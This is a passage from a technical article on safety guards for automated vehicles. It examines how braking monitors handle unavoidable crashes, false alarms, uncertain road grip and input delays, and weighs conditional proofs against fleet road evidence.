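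Places where a stopped car is in danger, such as a railway crossing, don't belong in the set of recoverable states. A designer who defines a crash only as the guarded car running into something will count a car stopped on the rails as safe.

### When every command fails the check

Blocking a command can cause harm when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a person steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it will hit them at 8 m/s. Every braking command therefore fails the monitor's check, and a monitor that can only pass or reject commands rejects both full braking and full throttle. But full braking would remove more than two thirds of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

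When a crash is unavoidable, the guard needs a second criterion, and the obvious one is the lowest speed at impact. Uber's software lacked this criterion in the Tempe crash and ruled out hard braking once a crash had become unavoidable. Differences in impact speed matter even at low speeds. In NHTSA's injury data, a pedestrian hit at up to 5 miles an hour has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious one or worse.

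A guard cannot always identify the less harmful command by comparing impact speeds. Swerving into the oncoming lane might save a pedestrian but kill someone in another car, so the guard would need to predict injuries as well as movements to compare swerving with braking. Braking in a straight line is easier to verify and to explain afterwards. It will occasionally be the worse choice, but a false alarm that triggers a swerve into oncoming traffic would be much worse than one that triggers braking.

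### Four ways to reduce the harm

Engineers can design the guard to brake gently when a hazard is possible and harder once it is confirmed. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second and then at 8 m/s² stops in 31 metres, compared with 25 if it had braked fully at once and 35 if it had waited half a second without braking. If the alarm is found to be false after that half second, the car has lost only 1.5 m/s. Graded braking therefore suits uncertain hazards at a distance, but the guard still needs to brake fully at once for a nearby hazard to avoid the extra six metres.

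Another remedy is to provide several fallbacks, such as stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder, continuing slowly to the next exit or clearing a junction. The Munich planner already tries braking first and swerving second. Having several fallbacks deals with railway crossings and bends, but engineers have to verify each one and the rule that chooses between them. The Cruise car could either stay where it was or pull over, and it pulled over because its software had classified the impact as a side-on collision. An error in its map also contributed. If its only fallback had been to stop and stay put, it would not have dragged anyone.

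A car that has already stopped can ask a person for help. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over, so waiting even a few seconds would have given them a chance to intervene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote help is far too slow to prevent the first collision, and it depends on a data connection and enough staff. The staff can also be wrong. They had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet in the video, but Cruise at first classed the event as minor based on their description. A waiting car also keeps blocking its lane, which is clearly less risky than moving after it has hit a person in a city street, but may not be after it has clipped a traffic cone on a motorway.

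Engineers can also raise the threshold so that the guard acts only on stronger evidence. Suppose a real danger arises once per 1,000 hours, and raising the threshold cuts false interventions from 36 to 6 per 1,000 hours but makes the guard miss one real danger in ten. Over 1,000 hours, that means 30 fewer false interventions and, on average, 0.1 more missed dangers. The change is worthwhile only if an average false intervention does more than 1/300 of the harm of a missed danger. That is unlikely for brief, mild braking, so the lower threshold is better in that case, but it could well be true for a full emergency stop in dense traffic.

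In the American dispute, Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h in the tests, partly to reduce false alarms. NHTSA estimated that each year this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death among pedestrians, a loss of 4.9% of the rule's benefits for them. Nobody has estimated how many people would escape injury because cars braked without cause less often, so the calculation is incomplete.

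### Measuring both kinds of harm

To produce that figure, manufacturers would have to record every intervention, along with how hard and how long the car braked, how close the vehicle behind was, and whether something was really in the way. Reviewers can usually tell from the recordings whether something was there. A count of complaints isn't an adequate substitute, because it leaves out most of the harmless events and many of the alarming ones.

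The chance that a false emergency stop leads to a crash is the hardest number to obtain. If the Honda complaints are representative, it is at most one or two in a hundred. As with the count of shared misses, engineers would need about 3,000 recorded false stops without a crash to show that the chance is below 0.1%. They would need separate counts for hard and gentle braking and for light and heavy traffic. A driverless fleet would need its own counts because it has no driver to cancel a false stop by pressing the accelerator.

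Researchers could check the result against crash records. When a manufacturer changes the sensitivity of its guard in a software update, the same cars drive the same roads before and after. Comparing how often per mile they hit the vehicle ahead, and how often the vehicle behind hits them, before and after the update would show the benefit and harm of the change. PARTS has the crash reports for this but not the mileage or a record of whether the system was on. Manufacturers whose cars send data back have both of these missing pieces and could publish them in response to NHTSA's request for evidence on false braking.

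## Does a proven guarantee survive real roads?

Several of the guards described so far come with a proof that the car will not crash if certain conditions hold. In the notation used earlier, $x$ is the car's situation, $\Omega$ the set of recoverable states, $F$ the set of crashes, $d$ whatever the designer cannot predict and $D$ the range of surprises allowed for. Whatever commands the network proposes, the proof establishes that

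$$x_0 \in \Omega \ \text{ and } \ d_t \in D \ \text{ for every } t \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \notin F \ \text{ for every } t$$

No command from the network can cause a crash of the kind in $F$ if the car starts in a recoverable state and responds as the guard's model predicts, the tyres grip as well as assumed, delays and position errors stay within stated limits, and other road users move only in the ways allowed for. If any of these conditions fails, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

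The definition of $F$ can also be narrower than it sounds. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, describe a guard that keeps a car on a track and count a failure only when the car's centre of gravity crosses the edge. A car 1.8 metres wide could have 90 centimetres of its body over the edge, or roll over, without counting as a failure.

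### The slower car on a slippery road

In the car-following case, the backup check passed the command to accelerate because the self-driving car needed 35.7 metres to stop and had 51.25. That calculation assumed braking of 6 m/s² for the self-driving car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead. Now suppose the road is slippery and both cars can brake only half as hard, but the guard still uses the old values. It passes the command again. If the driver ahead then brakes as hard as the road allows, the self-driving car needs

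$$20(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1)(0.1)^2 + \frac{20.1^2}{2(3)} = 69.3 \text{ metres}$$

and has only

$$45 + \frac{10^2}{2(4)} = 57.5 \text{ metres}$$

It hits the other car, which has already stopped, at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

Halving the grip doubles both cars' braking distances, adding 33.7 metres to the faster car's but only 6.25 to the other's. Rejecting the command would not have prevented the crash, because braking immediately from 20 m/s would still take 66.7 metres. The car had already left the set of states from which braking could prevent a crash, and the guard could not detect that. The RSS rule fails in the same way, because its safe distance rises from 40.75 to 71.25 metres with the halved values.

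### What the braking value depends on

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the assumptions behind the RSS distance one by one. Intel supported the work.

Slope is one factor they consider. If $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road, $g$ is gravity and the road falls at an angle $\theta$, the hardest possible braking is

$$b = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

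A 10% downhill slope reduces a car's maximum braking from 6 m/s² on level ground to 5.0, a loss of a sixth. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on level ground, the same slope reduces that to 2.0, a loss of a third.

Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet, and tyres grip less when they are cold or worn. The car ahead may stop faster than assumed because its owner has fitted better tyres, or because a boulder has fallen in front of it. In snow, the car ahead may be braking in cleared wheel tracks while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

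Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. These are some of their results, in metres (1 g is 9.8 m/s²):

| Braking of the car behind | Car ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 1 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 8.8 | 40.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 68.2 | 100.1 | 131.9 |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 306.3 | 338.2 | 370.0 |
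| 0.05–0.1 g | 663.5 | 695.3 | 727.2 |

A guard that always assumed worst-case conditions would keep the car 727 metres behind the next one, even on a dry summer day. To be useful, a guard needs a rough estimate of the tyres' grip, but gentle driving provides little information about it.

In the motorway simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the guard's estimate of grip changes only once the car is on a slippery patch. By then, braking may not be enough to avoid an obstacle on the patch or beyond it. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) calculates grip after a drive, which could provide a map for later cars. In simulation, its estimates are close to the true values but less accurate where the grip changes, and such a map cannot show ice that formed overnight. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*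 (2026) avoids estimating grip and sets the margin from the way the vehicle's body responds, but the vehicle can respond to a surface only once it is on it.

Correct information about the road surface can help a controller a lot. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a controller with fixed limits completed 6 of 18 runs in simulated snow and left the lane in the other 12. A controller that was told about the snow slowed before each bend and completed all 18. These results don't show how reliably a car would recognise snow.

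### Guards with the wrong grip value

Sahin and colleagues measured how large an error a guard can tolerate. Theirs is a learned guard that takes the grip as an input, and they don't claim a formal proof for it. In simulation, it had to restrain a controller that they had deliberately tuned badly, which left the track every time without the guard. With the correct grip value, the guard kept the car on the track in every run. It still did so when the value was wrong by about 0.10, but not when the error was larger:

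| True grip | Grip the guard assumed | Runs in which the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

The worst result in the table came from assuming normal grip on a slippery surface. Assuming too little grip also caused failures, because commands that suit a slippery bend can take a car off a dry one. A cautious grip estimate is therefore safe for setting following distance, but not always for steering.

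The guard was also tested in a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to leave the track. The surface had a grip of about 0.92, and the guard was set for values from 0.80 to 1.00. The car stayed on the track in every session. But all of these settings were closer to the actual grip than the ones that had failed in simulation, and the surface was always dry.

A stricter guard might leave enough margin to cope with larger errors. Borquez and Fisac tested this in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, using simulated F1TENTH cars. The driving network had learned on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and they tested it on three tracks with sharp corners, some to the right. The guard's margin, $h$, was the clearance to the track edge along the best of three emergency stops: straight, full left or full right. In each round, the guard allowed only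 commands that let $h$ shrink by no more than a fraction $\gamma$, and chose the one nearest to the network's command. The fraction $\gamma$ was 8% in the strict version and 55% in the permissive one.

A third version set $\gamma$ from the driving network's confidence, which it estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The autoencoder was trained on the driving network's laser scans, so it restores familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large error therefore indicates that the driving network is in a situation it was not trained for. The guard moved $\gamma$ towards 0.08 when scans were unfamiliar and towards 0.55 when they were familiar.

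Borquez and Fisac built the guard for a grip of 1.05, then lowered the grip to 0.6 without giving the guard the new value. Each version drove 60 laps at each level:

| Guard | Crashes, grip as assumed | Lap time | Crashes, lower grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Strict (0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
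| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

No guarded car crashed at the assumed grip, which is consistent with the proof. The proof covers every setting of $\gamma$ in that range, so a misleading confidence score can slow the car but not make it crash. At the lower grip, the car with the permissive guard crashed in a sixth of its laps and ran out of time in two more. The confidence-based guard was as safe as the strict one and half a second faster.

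However, the autoencoder cannot detect grip. Its error rose at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to be most dangerous there. Borquez and Fisac explicitly state that their method requires this coincidence. Black ice on a familiar straight motorway would not meet that condition, because the scans would look normal. Confidence would be high, and the guard would be at its most permissive just when the car ahead braked. The strict guard does not depend on this coincidence, and it was only 2% to 4% slower on these tracks.

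A guard can also be useful outside the conditions of its proof. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a similar test at 4 m/s on 16 obstacle layouts, with a guard built for a grip of 1.0. At a grip of 0.85, the planner was unsafe on three layouts without the guard and on none with it. At 0.70, it was unsafe on seven without the guard and on one with it. With so few layouts, the difference at 0.70 could still be due to chance ($p$ = 0.07).

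### The vehicle model, position errors and other drivers

The guarantee also assumes that the equations for the car's movement are accurate. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares a simple model, which ignores sideways slip, with a fuller one. At 15 m/s on a bend with a radius of 67 metres, the car in the fuller model drifts 1.04 metres outwards in 1.5 seconds. The earlier examples had only 85 centimetres of spare lane, so a guard that used the simple model to plan 1.5 seconds ahead could approve a path that crosses the line.

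A proof can easily account for position errors if they have a limit. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to two metres, the guard treats 45 metres as 43. But Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always a small probability that a noisy sensor will give a run of wildly wrong readings. The limit therefore only probably holds, and so does any conclusion that depends on it.

Other drivers can suddenly break the assumptions behind the guarantee. One may cut in too close, or the car ahead may swerve and reveal a much slower one just beyond it. The guard can recalculate at once, but it may already be too late to avoid a crash.

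### When the verdict comes too late

A guard checks a command using measurements taken before the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) lists computation, communication and the vehicle's own response as causes of delay.

On a dry road, the backup controller in the car-following case took over after 1.2 seconds, with about one metre to spare. If the driver ahead brakes hard at that moment and the guard's verdict is late, the network keeps accelerating until it arrives:

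| Delay | Distance travelled before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 m | stops with 1.1 m to spare |
| 0.05 s | 1.1 m | collision at 1.4 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2.1 m | collision at 4.1 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 4.3 m | collision at 6.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 10.7 m | collision at 11.7 m/s |

A heavy vehicle can realistically take half a second to respond to a command. In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) simulated a truck with that delay behind a vehicle making an emergency stop. With a controller that ignored the delay, the truck got closer than the safe distance. A second controller kept the safe distance by using commands that had been sent but had not yet taken effect to predict the truck's state half a second later, and applying the safety condition to that state. However, the prediction in that test also used exact information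 about how the vehicle ahead would brake, which the truck would have to receive by radio.

Longer delays make the prediction less accurate. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021), the vehicle is then guaranteed only to stay within a larger set of states, some outside the original safe set. Always assuming the longest possible delay makes a guard overly cautious. Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, reduce this caution by narrowing the range of possible delays during operation.

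The Munich design avoids the danger of a slow check because the car keeps following its last approved plan until a new one passes. The guard still has to account for slow brakes in its calculation.

### Building the error into the guard

Engineers can also measure how far the real vehicle departs from the model and add a margin for it. Alan, Taylor and colleagues did this with a heavy truck without a trailer in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022). Their first guard was an ordinary barrier function, which lets the safety margin shrink only gradually. It worked in simulation, but in road tests, with the truck travelling at 16 m/s and the vehicle ahead braking hard, the truck came closer than the safe distance every time. Its brakes responded late, so its actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s².

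The researchers then made the condition stricter:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \frac{k^2}{\epsilon(h)} \qquad\qquad \epsilon(h) = \epsilon_0 e^{\lambda h}$$

Here $h$ is the margin, $\alpha$ is its decay rate and $k$ is the effect of a change in acceleration on $\dot h$. The new term shrinks as the margin grows. In the car-following case, where $k$ is 1.8, setting $\epsilon_0$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.4 makes the term add 1.6 m/s² of braking when the margin is 2 metres and 0.1 m/s² when it is 9 metres.

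The proof for this version allows the margin to become negative, down to a limit $h^*$ that depends on the largest error in acceleration, $\delta$:

$$h^* = -\frac{\epsilon(h^*)\,\delta^2}{4\alpha}$$

Alan and colleagues set $\delta$ to 4.5 m/s², slightly above the largest error they had measured. They tested each setting three times, and the truck kept the safe distance in five of the nine settings. The last column below shows how much the truck added to its intended following distance of 25 metres.

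| $\epsilon_0$ | $\lambda$ | Proven limit $h^*$ | Smallest margin in the tests | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

The successful settings lengthened the gap by at least 17%, and one doubled it. The setting with the strongest proven limit, in the last row, failed to keep the distance. The proof allowed a shortfall of 3.8 metres, so this result is consistent with it. But the safe distance at a standstill was two metres, so a shortfall of 3.8 metres could mean a collision. The tests are better evidence than the proof that the truck would stop in time, although they cover only one braking manoeuvre.

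A safety margin for uncertain grip can slow the car less. Sahin and colleagues made their guard safe for any grip within 10% of its estimate, which lowered the average speed on unfamiliar tracks by between 0.5% and 8%. They measured this only with correct estimates, so they found how much the margin slows the car but not how much protection it adds.

### Conditional proofs or road evidence

Koopman and colleagues want to keep the proofs and deal with the uncertainty separately. They would divide the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or hills with patches of ice. Each region would have its own limits on grip and braking, its own proof and its own worst-case test on a track. The car would use weather, maps and its own measurements to work out which region it is in. Before a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would switch to a region that allows for ice,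 even if it had detected none. In the slippery car-following case, this would have slowed the car well before the gap reached 45 metres.

The remaining question is whether the car has chosen the right region. This is clearer than asking whether the car is safe, and engineers can test it separately. But the software that chooses the region then matters as much for safety as the guard does, and Koopman and colleagues left most of its design to future work.

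People who trust only road evidence can reply that every list of conditions and crashes will leave something out, while a fleet's record includes whatever goes wrong. Waymo's recalls support them, because a proof about following distances or lane edges would not have covered the failures involved. In June 2026, the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after cars drove into motorway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco (2026), *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones*). Some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety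 Recalls On The Same Day*).

The recalls also show the weakness of road evidence, because it revealed the fault only after cars had driven into the construction zones. A fleet's record applies mainly to the weather the fleet has driven in. Millions of miles in dry cities are weak evidence about the first icy morning in a new city, but a proof with the right braking value applies there from the first day.

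The two kinds of evidence fit together. For the crashes that a proof covers, and if the proof and the code are correct,

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{conditions fail}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{conditions fail})$$

Suppose the road is more slippery than the guard assumes for one hour in 1,000, and the guarded car crashes once in 1,000 such hours. The car would then have one such crash per million hours of driving. Ordinary driving can establish fairly quickly how often roads are that slippery. Establishing the crash rate on such roads would take about 3,000 crash-free hours on them, and a fleet would need three million hours of ordinary driving to collect those hours. Test tracks can provide them sooner, if the tracks resemble real roads.

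To settle the dispute, manufacturers would have to record the guard's assumptions alongside the actual braking, delays, position errors and movements of other road users. If a crash that the proof rules out happened while every value was within its assumed limits, the proof or the code would have to be wrong. If such crashes were rare and happened only outside those limits, the conditional proof would be working as intended. If they were about as common as in similar cars without the guard, the proof would have little practical value, even if it was mathematically correct. Braking is the hardest of these values to record, because the only way to measure how hard a car can brake is to brake that hard. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars test their brakes occasionally as they drive.
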